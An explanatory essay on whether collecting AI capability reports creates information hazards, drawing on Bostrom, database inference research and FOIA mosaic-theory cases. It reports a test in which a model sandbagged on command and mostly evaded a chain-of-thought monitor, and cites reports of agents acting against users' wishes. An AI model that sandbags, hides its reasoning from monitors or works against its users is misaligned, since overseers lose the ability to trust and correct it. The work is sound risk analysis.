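# Information hazards from collecting AI capability reports

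## What AI capability reports contain and why collecting them raises a question

Companies that build AI systems test what those systems can do in fields where their help could cause serious harm, chiefly biology, chemistry and computer hacking. Governments and independent groups run similar tests. A *capability report* is a document stating what an AI system can do in such a field, how the testers established this, or how well the system's safeguards stopped it from helping with harmful requests. Publishers release these reports one at a time, so they also decide which details to leave out one report at a time. A *collection* puts many capability reports in one place, sorted and searchable, so a reader can compare findings that no publisher reviewed together.

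A collection of AI capability reports would help defenders such as security teams, health agencies, regulators, safety researchers, and anyone else who uses the reports to prevent harm. However, attackers could also read it.

### Who writes capability reports

Developers publish their capability reports as "system cards", long documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3 with what was then the most capable model the company had broadly released. OpenAI amended the card on three later days that month, so anyone collecting it has to choose a version. Anthropic also publishes system cards, and its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares their hacking ability with that of the company's earlier models.

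The most important government bodies here are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also test foreign models. For example, CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about three weeks after its release.

Independent evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks; Irregular, a security company; and METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do unaided. Their findings often reach the public in documents published by other organizations. The Astra card, for instance, summarizes tests by SecureBio, Irregular and AISI as well as OpenAI's own, so it is already a small collection of capability findings.

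### What the reports contain

The simplest thing a capability report contains is a test score. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, and the model got 55.78% fully right. OpenAI compared this with a baseline of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

Scores are hard to compare because models refuse some questions and evaluators treat those refusals differently. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a success to get an upper bound on the model's knowledge, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio instead drops refused questions from the total. Anyone who copies such numbers into one table without reading the methods will be comparing scores that were calculated differently, which limits what the collection can reveal.

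A careful compiler can make results from different tests comparable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines results from several hacking tests on a single scale, using a statistical method related to the one exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. On this scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so a 200-point lead would mean about 3.2 times the odds.

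Other tests measure whole operations. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range the institute has built, which has stronger security controls than its predecessor and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, which for GPT-6.2 Astra meant twelve out of twelve, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the tests measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get out of them. That difference is large for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it shrinks or disappears for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can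 download, run and modify.

Reports also describe *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a system can do. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompting or longer runs might have produced more. The effect can be large. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares plain models with similar models running inside the best externally built software for planning and tool use. In late 2024, the added software raised the average success rate on a public software engineering test by almost 40%. A reader who learns which method worked learns how to get more from a model than its ordinary users do, so elicitation details are more sensitive than a bare score.

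A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and where they would probably get stuck. OpenAI distinguishes a novice pursuing a known biological threat from an expert pursuing a new one. For hacking, it lists three kinds of catastrophe that its safeguards must prevent, including the disruption of industrial control systems. The company also developed three detailed biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It kept these out of the public card but showed them to selected outsiders for comment. This is a simple case of tiered disclosure, in which the public, vetted groups and the developer see different levels of detail.

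Capability reports also describe weaknesses in safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking during their tests. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but for certain kinds of malicious request, expert attackers needed 40 times as much effort with one model as with another released six months apart. Some weaknesses concern oversight of the model itself. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public account of Astra's safeguards is a summary of an internal report, and OpenAI removed details that could help attackers.

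Some reports describe incidents, in which a system did something harmful or forbidden that was not a planned part of a test. In the summer of 2026, a security incident during OpenAI's model evaluations affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026) investigated, and its staff visited OpenAI's premises three times, the last two to fill gaps they had noted in their earlier findings. OpenAI wrote that it tightened its controls on training and testing to address vulnerabilities the incident had exposed. Such an account helps other developers because it identifies the control that failed, and an attacker might want it for the same reason.

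### Information hazards and attention hazards

OpenAI said it withheld its biological scenarios because they "may pose information hazards". Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines the term as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that can also cause harm.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may give a well-prepared person all the guidance they need, even without specifics. Sometimes showing that something is possible can be enough. AISI's announcement that two models had broken into its hardest range carries some of this hazard even without any technical details, though it also warns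 the people who have to defend such networks.

An *attention hazard*, the type most directly relevant to collections, arises from pointing people to a danger they could have found but had not noticed. Bostrom reasoned that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker who wants the most effective one faces an enormous search. Anyone who singles out a few potent options shortens that search, even if every option was already in print. He inferred that the better defenders concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. He also sorted hazards by their effect, and used *enemy hazard* for cases where information makes an actual or potential enemy stronger.

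A collection that only copies published reports adds no new measurements, but one that also sorts them by field and ranks the models directs readers' attention. It could therefore still do harm even if everything in it was already public. Bostrom called it a mistake to suppose that repeating a public idea can do no further harm.

Bostrom was just as clear that hiding information can backfire. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom thought rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may also infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. His paper provides terms for describing the problem but no reason to think that the hazard from any particular collection is large.

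### Collections that already exist

Several organisations have already published collections of capability findings. AISI's trends report draws on two years of testing and more than 30 systems, and covers hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society. A UK government factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), dates the report to December 18, 2025. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public version mostly gives aggregated results. AISI wrote that it aimed to show broad trends rather than compare specific models or developers, and it withheld details of high-risk test tasks.

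For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. The companies supplied extensive non-public information, and the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately went against what their users wanted, according to the news site The Decoder.

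The *International AI Safety Report*, now in its second edition, is broader. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), it assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks follow and how people might manage them, with guidance from more than 100 experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said it was meant to give decision-makers rigorous evidence, in a statement reproduced in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

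These three works are syntheses, so their writers chose what to include and could blur or drop a detail that looked dangerous next to another. A searchable collection of whole reports keeps each detail attached to its model name, test and date, and readers combine the details themselves. This makes the collection more useful to a researcher who wants to check a claim, but it also means that no editor has a chance to notice a dangerous combination.

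### An invented example: six reports

Suppose a collection holds six reports about one dangerous field. The reports, their publishers and a downloadable model called Model M are all imaginary.

| Report | Publisher | What it contains | What its reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A government institute | Scores of three freely available models on a standard test | How other free models compare |
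| 2 | A university group | Scores of the remaining free models on the same test, with Model M on top | How these compare with the institute's three |
| 3 | An independent evaluator | An elicitation method that raised one unnamed model's score, with the score before and after | Which model it was |
| 4 | The same evaluator, a year earlier | Starting scores of several named models, including Model M | Any way of raising them |
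| 5 | Model M's developer | The safeguards that Model M has | Whether the list has gaps |
| 6 | A safety research group | The safeguards that comparable models usually have in this field | Which model lacks which |

Reports 1 and 2 together show that Model M is the most capable free model in the field. The "before" score in report 3 matches only Model M's entry in report 4, so the elicitation method in report 3 worked on Model M. The safeguards listed in report 6 but not in report 5 are the ones Model M lacks. Someone who reads all six reports therefore knows which model to download, how to get more out of it and which safeguards won't stop them. No publisher was careless, and none could have spotted the problem by rereading its own report.

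A single real report can contain more than one of the three facts. On one official page, UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and stated that Kimi K3's safeguards had allowed it to help develop attacks, so a reader gets two of the facts without collecting anything. The same page also includes a reassuring result. On 41 tasks involving known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Elicitation is missing more often than the other two facts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* names GLM-5.2 as the leading open-weight model at the time of testing and reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's evaluations of such models, but AISI had not pursued specific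 elicitation methods and thought its scores were slightly low as a result.

AISI had a defensive reason to publish that ranking. It found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before today's best hacking ability becomes available without the same safeguards. They cannot know how long they have unless somebody names the leading open model, but naming it also shows attackers which model to download.

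### The question

In law, the argument that harmless items can reveal something sensitive when combined is called the mosaic theory. AI developers already accept a version of it for their own users. OpenAI, for example, warns that a person can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. Whether the argument also applies to a collection of capability reports, and how strongly, depends on what the collection is compared with.

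An attacker without the collection can still use a search engine to find the reports, and probably an AI system to read them. Let *p* be the chance that a given attacker learns all three facts about Model M with the collection, and *q* the chance without it. The collection is responsible only for the difference, *p* − *q*. A patient and skilled group might have found and matched the six reports anyway, so the difference would be close to zero and the collection would only save the group some hours. For someone who would never have thought to compare report 3 with report 4, the difference could be most of *p*. Even then, the three facts matter only to the extent that they give the attacker *uplift*, meaning more ability than the attacker would have without them. A collection's *marginal risk* is the harm it adds beyond what attackers could do by assembling the same items themselves. Defenders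 have their own *p* and *q*, and restricting the collection also lowers their chance of learning the facts.

A documented attack that drew on such a collection would settle part of this question, but publishers' reasons for withholding details are precautionary. OpenAI wrote about what its scenarios might do, and AISI wrote about preventing misuse. Neither statement cites an attack that anyone has traced to capability reports, single or collected, and neither rules one out. Such an attack would be hard to identify, because someone who only reads public pages leaves little evidence connecting the reading to what they do later.

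## Theory: when a whole reveals more than its parts

There are five ways a collection of capability reports could make an attacker more likely to learn something useful. Association and completeness reveal facts that aren't in any single report. Gathering, expert selection and prominence make existing facts easier to find, trust or notice.

### Five mechanisms

*Association* is a link between items that reveals a fact no single item contains. In the six-report example, reports 3 and 4 contain the same score, which reveals that the elicitation method worked on Model M. If the evaluator had rounded its scores so that three models shared that score, the reader would have had three candidate models instead of one.

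*Completeness* makes gaps and trends visible. A reader can't conclude from report 2 that Model M is the best free model until report 1 rules out the other three. The absence of a safeguard from report 5 is informative only if the developer listed every safeguard it had. With several years of reports, a reader could also see which safeguards had stopped improving.

*Gathering* saves search effort without adding any facts, so it matters most to attackers who would otherwise have given up.

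*Expert selection* shows an attacker which methods are reliable. Suppose twenty methods for getting more out of free models circulate online, and only the one in report 3 works. An attacker who tried them in random order would need ten or eleven attempts on average to find it. If a compiler tests the methods and keeps only report 3, the attacker needs only one. A collection that accepts every report gives much less help of this kind.

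*Prominence* creates an attention hazard. If the collection's front page ranks free models by ability, even a casual visitor learns that Model M comes first. Bostrom suggested that the "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how promising it is, and a public ranking adds to the buzz.

These mechanisms need different remedies. Rounding the scores in report 4 weakens the association, but the collection still saves readers just as much time. Removing the ranking reduces prominence, though a patient reader can rebuild the ranking from the reports.

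### When two harms exceed their sum

Let *h*(A) be the harm that attackers could be expected to do with report A, beyond what they would do with neither report, and define *h*(B) and *h*(A, B) in the same way. The reports are more dangerous together than apart if

*h*(A, B) > *h*(A) + *h*(B).

Two reports can each do almost no harm alone but close to the maximum harm together if an attack needs a fact from each. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each fact unaided. With only one report, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting both facts, but with both reports the attacker is certain to have them. Arvin Quist, a specialist in classification rules, argued that harmless items add up to zero harm, but this assumes that harms add, which isn't true in this case.

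To calculate the size of the excess, let *a* and *b* be the chances that the attacker finds the first and second facts unaided. Assume the two searches are independent, and measure harm as the added chance that the attacker holds both facts.

- With neither report, the chance of having both facts is *ab*.
- With report A it is *b*, so *h*(A) = *b* − *ab*.
- With report B it is *a*, so *h*(B) = *a* − *ab*.
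- With both reports it is 1, so *h*(A, B) = 1 − *ab*.

The joint harm exceeds the sum of the two separate harms by (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), the chance that the attacker would have missed both facts. This excess is 98 percentage points if the attacker had a 1% chance of finding each fact, and one point if the chance was 90%. The condition therefore matters most for facts that are hard to find, and very little for facts that any competent attacker already has.

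Two reports can also do less harm together than the sum of the harm each would do alone. If reports A and B describe two elicitation methods that work equally well on Model M, an attacker who has one gains little from the other.

The condition compares having the reports with not having them, but a collection of published reports gathers material that is already public. Two reports can satisfy the condition while collecting them adds no harm, if every capable attacker has already read both. A collection can also add harm when the condition fails, by bringing more attackers to a report that was dangerous on its own. The condition is therefore more useful for helping publishers choose which pairs of reports to check than for deciding whether to restrict a collection.

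### Inference and aggregation in databases

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton's *Secure Databases* (1979) describes a version of this problem for databases, using two sets. UNKNOWN holds the data a user is not allowed to know, and KNOWN holds what the user already knows, including things not explicitly in the database. Each query enlarges KNOWN, and security fails once the two sets overlap.

*NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, separates two problems. The *inference problem* is that users can deduce protected information from information they are allowed to see. The *aggregation problem* arises when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. A collection can be sensitive because it links different kinds of data, such as an employee's name and salary, or because it contains many items of one kind. The standard example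 of the second is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified.

The survey discusses what the telephone-book rule was supposed to protect, which might be the size of the staff, the strength of one department or the identity of special employees. Until somebody decides which, nobody can say how many entries are too many. Network failures are an easier case. An attacker who knows about one or two broken circuits can do little, but a list of every broken circuit may reveal that the whole network temporarily depends on a single point. The harm comes from the list's completeness and can appear quite suddenly as the list fills up.

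A good remedy for a sensitive link is to store it in a separate table and protect that table. This wouldn't help with reports 3 and 4, because nobody stored the link between them. It consists of two matching numbers, both already published. For aggregates of many similar items, such as the model scores in reports 1 and 2, Ashby and colleagues found no general remedy, and they noted that some researchers considered rules for aggregates fundamentally unsound.

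Rules that check each query separately fail when two permitted answers together reveal a secret. Suppose a payroll database gives total pay only for groups of five or more people. A user asks for the total for a ten-person department, then for the nine members other than Alice. Both queries obey the rule, but subtracting the second answer from the first gives Alice's salary.

Limits on the size of an answer have the same weakness. If more than 300 of a database's 1,000 entries are sensitive together, a user limited to 100 entries per query can still collect that many with four queries. Ashby and colleagues described a stricter design that divides the entries into ten blocks of 100 and lets each user open only three. However, two users who open different blocks could hold 600 entries between them, and an honest user who needs something from a fourth block can't get it.

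The next step is to track what each user has already seen. The survey describes a design by Motro, Marks and Jajodia that counts the actual records disclosed to each user and refuses further queries once the count passes a threshold. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo list two objections to tracking queries: it is resource-intensive, and it fails when users collude. The slides also note that people can combine information outside the database, beyond its controls. This last problem is especially serious for capability reports. A reader may already have five of the six from their publishers' websites and need only one from the collection, so the collection's log would show a single harmless download.

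Privacy researchers have measured how much combining datasets can reveal. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) begins with an invented case in which two hospitals separately publish anonymised patient records. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode, and that she visited both hospitals. She could be any of four patients in one table and any of six in the other, but only one diagnosis appears in both groups, so the employer learns her illness.

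They then tested the attack on two real census datasets, treating occupation as the secret. From each dataset they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately so that each person was hidden in a group of at least five. Comparing the groups revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. Further releases exposed more people when the groups were small but made little difference when the groups were large. Publishing coarser data can therefore limit what a collector gains, which supports AISI's choice to publish mostly aggregated results.

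A general theorem by Dinur and Nissim shows that publishing enough independent statistics about a confidential database allows others to reconstruct it with very little error, as *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) explains. The US Census Bureau tried this reconstruction on its own 2010 tables, and 46% of the reconstructed rows matched real ones, according to *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022). The theorem has limits, because many different databases may fit the same published figures, as *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out.

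These results prove that separately safe releases can be unsafe together, but they concern tables in which every record has the same form, and capability reports are much less uniform. A reader couldn't calculate the biological scenarios that OpenAI withheld, no matter how many published test scores they had. Differential privacy, the statisticians' best defence, doesn't transfer well either. It adds calibrated random noise, and Ganta and colleagues showed that its protection holds whatever else an attacker knows. A publisher can similarly add noise to a score, but no equivalent change to a description of an elicitation method would leave it both safe and useful.

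*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) warns that without such a guarantee, an agency may have to abandon a planned release because it interacts with earlier ones, even though each release is low-risk alone. The publisher of report 3 was in this position, since report 4 had been out for a year.

### An attacker who needs five facts

Suppose that an attack requires five facts and that an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a collection raises the chance for each fact to 90%, the chance of finding all five rises to about 59%. The attacker is then about nineteen times as likely to find the full set, although each fact is only 1.8 times as likely to be found.

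The gain depends heavily on the attacker's starting point. If the collection raises an attacker's chance of finding each fact from 90% to 95%, the chance of finding them all rises from 59% to 77%. That is a gain of 18 percentage points, compared with 56 for the weaker attacker.

| Invented case | Chance of success without the collection | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| All five facts needed, each chance rises from 50% to 90% | 3% | 59% |
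| All five needed, each chance rises from 90% to 95% | 59% | 77% |
| All five needed, half the attackers start at 90% per fact and half at 10%, and all reach 90% | 30% | 59% |
| Any one of five facts is enough, each chance rises from 50% to 90% | 97% | over 99% |

The third row relaxes the assumption of independence. The average chance per fact is still 50%, but someone who finds one fact is probably a skilled searcher who will find the others too. The starting figure is therefore 30% instead of 3%, and the collection's contribution falls from 56 points to about 30. All the gain goes to the unskilled half of searchers, because the skilled half already had a 90% chance per fact. Multiplying average chances would exaggerate the collection's effect.

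Risk modellers handle the problem with conditional probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats a hacking operation as a series of steps that must all succeed, and multiplies together the probability of each step given that the one before succeeded. This remains correct when the steps are related. The paper uses a different formula where any one of several techniques would be enough. The table's last row shows why the distinction matters, since an attacker with five alternatives has little need for a collection.

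Dependence can also make a collection more harmful. An attacker with time for only four searches never finds five separate facts, however good each search is, so gathering the facts in one place could raise the chance of finding all five from zero to 59%. The collection also creates dependence, because whoever finds it finds everything in it. If half of all attackers discover the collection and have a 90% chance of finding each fact, while the rest still have a 50% chance, the average chance per fact is 70%. Treating the facts as independent would then give a 17% chance of finding all five, but the true figure is 31%.

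An attacker who has all the facts must still carry out the attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides a biological attack into stages and notes that some are limited mainly by information and others mostly by physical obstacles or hands-on skill. If the stages that need more than information together succeed one time in a hundred, the collection's 56-point gain shrinks to about half a point. The chance of completing every stage can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest one, so a collection that helps only with the easier stages adds little to the overall chance of success.

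Easing several steps of an attack could still change who is most likely to carry one out. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models biological attackers as a few powerful actors and many weak ones. When attacks require many steps, any that occur would probably come from powerful actors. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source because there are so many of them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this result to argue that a tool can add to biological risk without helping an attacker with every step. It also argues that ESM3, a biological AI model, could ease four of seven steps. A collection of capability reports might have the same effect if it removed steps that consist of finding things out.

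### Choosing the baseline

The gap between the 56-point gain and the 18-point gain is a difference in marginal risk, the harm that the collection itself adds. The term became common in the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), asked what risk such models add compared with existing technologies, closed models or another relevant baseline. Their six-part method includes describing the risk and the existing defences before looking for evidence of added risk.

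A figure for marginal risk means little unless its baseline is stated. Murray and colleagues used as their baseline a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI. For a collection, the appropriate baseline is today's world, in which the reports are public and attackers have search engines and AI systems. Experiments have to measure how well those systems can find and match scattered reports.

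The baseline also changes over time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that comparing a model with its alternatives on release day doesn't settle how much harm it could cause later, partly because users can retrain it and weaken its safeguards. A collection's marginal risk can also rise or fall. Better search tools reduce it because attackers need the collection less. A new report can increase it by revealing more in combination with an earlier report than either does alone, even if the compiler carefully reviewed every earlier report.

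### Does publication help defenders more?

All these calculations leave out defenders, who gain from the same facts. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when publishing research reduces or increases misuse. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers tend to publish software flaws after giving the maker time to prepare a fix.

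In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are able enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

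Software flaws score well on these criteria because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and may install automatically. Locks score badly because they can be hard to fix. When a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often more like the locks, because it exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

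Their conclusion concerns research that reveals something new, so it doesn't carry over directly to a collection of published reports. The top of the Goldilocks zone is lower for a collection, because attackers who can find and match the reports themselves don't need it, even if they couldn't have made the discovery. Fewer attackers therefore benefit. But the framework also takes into account how much else an attacker needs besides the publication. A single report rarely contains everything, and a collection may supply the rest.

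One part of the framework seems to conflict with marginal risk. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the excuse that a paper adds little to the existing literature, or that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This makes sense for the publishers of the six reports, who could each say their own report was harmless, and for a compiler who points to rival collections. But the original reports would stay online even if every compiler stopped, so a compiler can reasonably count them in the baseline.

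A collection may also favour defenders in a way that a single paper can't. Suppose that ten free models would each serve an attacker's purpose, and that anyone has a 50% chance of learning about each. The attacker needs only one and will almost certainly find it, with or without a collection. A regulator who needs to know about all ten has a 0.1% chance of doing so, which rises to 35% if a collection lifts the chance for each model to 90%. Nearly all the benefit of the collection therefore goes to the regulator. The result reverses if the attacker needs a full set of facts, as in the five-fact example.

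Defenders' use of the knowledge depends on where the model runs. If a collection reveals a missing safeguard in a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can add the safeguard for every user at once. Nobody can do that for copies of Model M that people have already downloaded. Defenders would have to protect the possible targets instead, which is practical for software that updates itself but much harder for a population exposed to a pathogen with no vaccine.

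## Court cases on the mosaic theory

Probability theory shows that harmless facts can become dangerous in combination, but not how often this happens. American judges have ruled on particular combinations since the 1970s, usually after officials cited the mosaic theory to refuse a request for government records. The rulings record the harm officials predicted and the evidence they offered, so they are an obvious place to look for cases in which collecting harmless items did damage.

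### The Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from US executive agencies, which can withhold information under nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, where the agency has to justify it. The agency must also release any parts of a record it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. This requirement, called segregability, makes the mosaic theory harder to apply because each part of a mosaic is harmless by itself.

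Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* describes how the Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that judges had no power to check classification for themselves, and how Congress gave them that power the next year over President Ford's veto. Judges can now inspect disputed records in private and must consider the classification afresh. But the committee that settled the law's final wording expected them to give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit (a sworn written statement), because officials have special insight into what disclosure might do.

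The affidavit is usually the main evidence. A government declaration published by the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026) lists what the agency must establish. An authorised official must have classified the information, the government must own, produce or control it, and it must fall within a listed category. The official must also have decided that disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. These requirements do not include an example of past damage.

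### How the theory developed

An early version of the theory helped the CIA control what a former officer published. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the agency wanted Victor Marchetti to submit his writings about it for review before publication, and the appeals court upheld this requirement for classified information. The judges reasoned that the importance of one item may depend on knowing many others, so something trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone with "a broad view of the scene" (quoted in Quist, 1991, *Classification of Compilations of Information*). This was a reason to trust officials over judges, who lack that broad view. In the Progressive case of 1979, the government again tried to stop publication, this time of a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

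The metaphor comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued the government for intercepting their communications, and the government refused to confirm or deny doing so. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the refusal. Quist quotes the court's comparison of modern intelligence gathering to "the construction of a mosaic", in which analysts fit together thousands of harmless pieces until they can see the whole.

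Two years later the D.C. Circuit applied the idea to FOIA. *Halperin v. CIA* (1980) concerned a request for the amounts the CIA had paid in legal fees. According to Schulhofer, the court acknowledged that releasing this information posed no apparent danger to national security. It ruled for the CIA anyway because the figures, combined with other small leads, might help someone identify a covert transaction.

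The Supreme Court borrowed this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which concerned the names of people and institutions that had done research for MKULTRA, a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court decided the case under a different exemption, for records that another statute protects, but its statement that the CIA's judgements are "worthy of great deference" has influenced Exemption 1 cases. Schulhofer concludes that most courts now ask only whether the agency had a reasonable basis for secrecy, a test that Congress rejected in 1974.

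### Four cases about lists

Four cases concerned lists, so they resemble a collection of capability reports more closely than a case about legal fees does.

The government lost the first case, *Florence v. United States Department of Defense* (1976), which concerned a request for the July 1974 issue of the Pentagon's Technical Abstract Bulletin. The bulletin indexed research reports written for the military, and its staff had reworded the titles of classified reports so that every title was unclassified. According to Quist, the Pentagon issued the index openly for several years, then began to classify it because the titles together seemed to reveal the direction of defence research. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the Pentagon to release every unclassified entry. Because the judge relied on segregability, she needed no evidence of harm and did not decide whether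 the Pentagon had classified the index properly. Since every title was unclassified, the Pentagon released the whole document.

Another judge on the same court reached the opposite result in *Halperin v. National Sec. Council* (1978). Morton Halperin had worked for the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, and had helped create its system of numbered memoranda. He asked for two lists giving the number and exact title of every study memorandum and decision memorandum since January 20, 1969. When the NSC refused, he asked for only the unclassified titles.

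The NSC's staff secretary swore that even these titles, "in their totality", would show a foreign analyst which issues gravely concerned the United States and how the president resolved them. According to other affidavits, the lists would reveal the focus and timing of foreign policy. The judge ruled for the NSC but left Halperin free to request any existing list that had edited titles in scrambled order. Quist inferred that the order and dates, more than the titles, may have decided the case.

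The NSC has since declassified most of the Nixon-era memoranda in full, according to the Nixon Library's *National Security Memoranda*. The Federation of American Scientists hosts a list of declassified titles in both series. The judge may still have been right, because a list that exposed current policy in the 1970s could be harmless decades later. A restriction on a compilation may therefore need an expiry date.

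In the third case, a newspaper reporter asked for four resource ratings, which indicate combat readiness, for each of the Army's 168 major combat units, or 672 ratings in all. An Army regulation stated that a single unit's ratings were unclassified, although the Army argued that this referred only to the raw data. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings, partly because different people could each ask about one unit and pool the answers.

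The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982). Three generals had sworn that the Army had always treated the information as classified, and the Army argued that the complete set was more sensitive because it would reveal the Army's combat potential. The court held that such affidavits deserve "the utmost deference", according to a Department of Justice summary.

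The trial judge had identified the collusion problem that defeats many database controls. The Army answered that it would have noticed a series of separate requests very early and refused them. This was credible because the Army held every rating and received every request. Nobody is in that position with capability reports, which come from many publishers and are already online. The case is also weak evidence about individually harmless items because, as Quist points out, the Army changed its regulation immediately after first refusing the reporter, so that even a single unit's ratings were classified.

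The Third Circuit's *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) contains the most useful analysis. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker peace organisation, asked for the Technical Abstract Bulletins from 1983 onwards. Each entry gave a report's title, author, date and contract number, and sometimes a summary.

The Pentagon argued that someone who read all the entries could infer where US weapons research was heading. It said even a subject's disappearance would be informative, because the bulletins left out Top Secret reports and a project might therefore vanish from them just as it neared success. The AFSC replied that a project might also vanish because the Pentagon had dropped it. The judges thought that an adversary who knew one of these two explanations must be true could still use the disappearance to decide where to concentrate its spying.

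The AFSC also argued that the Pentagon had to release every unclassified title, as in *Florence*. The judges rejected this because a theory about harmless items would be useless if agencies had to release every harmless item. They then described three ways in which a compilation might do damage, with a possible remedy for each:

- The order in which officials wrote the documents might be revealing, in which case the agency could delete the dates.
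- A reader with enough entries might guess the whole picture, as with an unfinished jigsaw. The agency could release fewer entries, but the judges left it to the Pentagon to say how many were too many.
- Reports on related subjects might support a damaging inference. If this depended on the summaries, the agency could delete them and release the titles.

The two sides disagreed about how many of the entries contained a summary. The AFSC's expert had read four of the 26 bulletins from 1983 and said that very few did. A Pentagon official reported that 9,083 of 12,334 entries did, or 74%, but he had counted them in a computer file that might not match the published bulletins. The judges sent the case back to the lower court to settle the question. One judge dissented, arguing that the number of summaries didn't matter if the titles alone could reveal too much.

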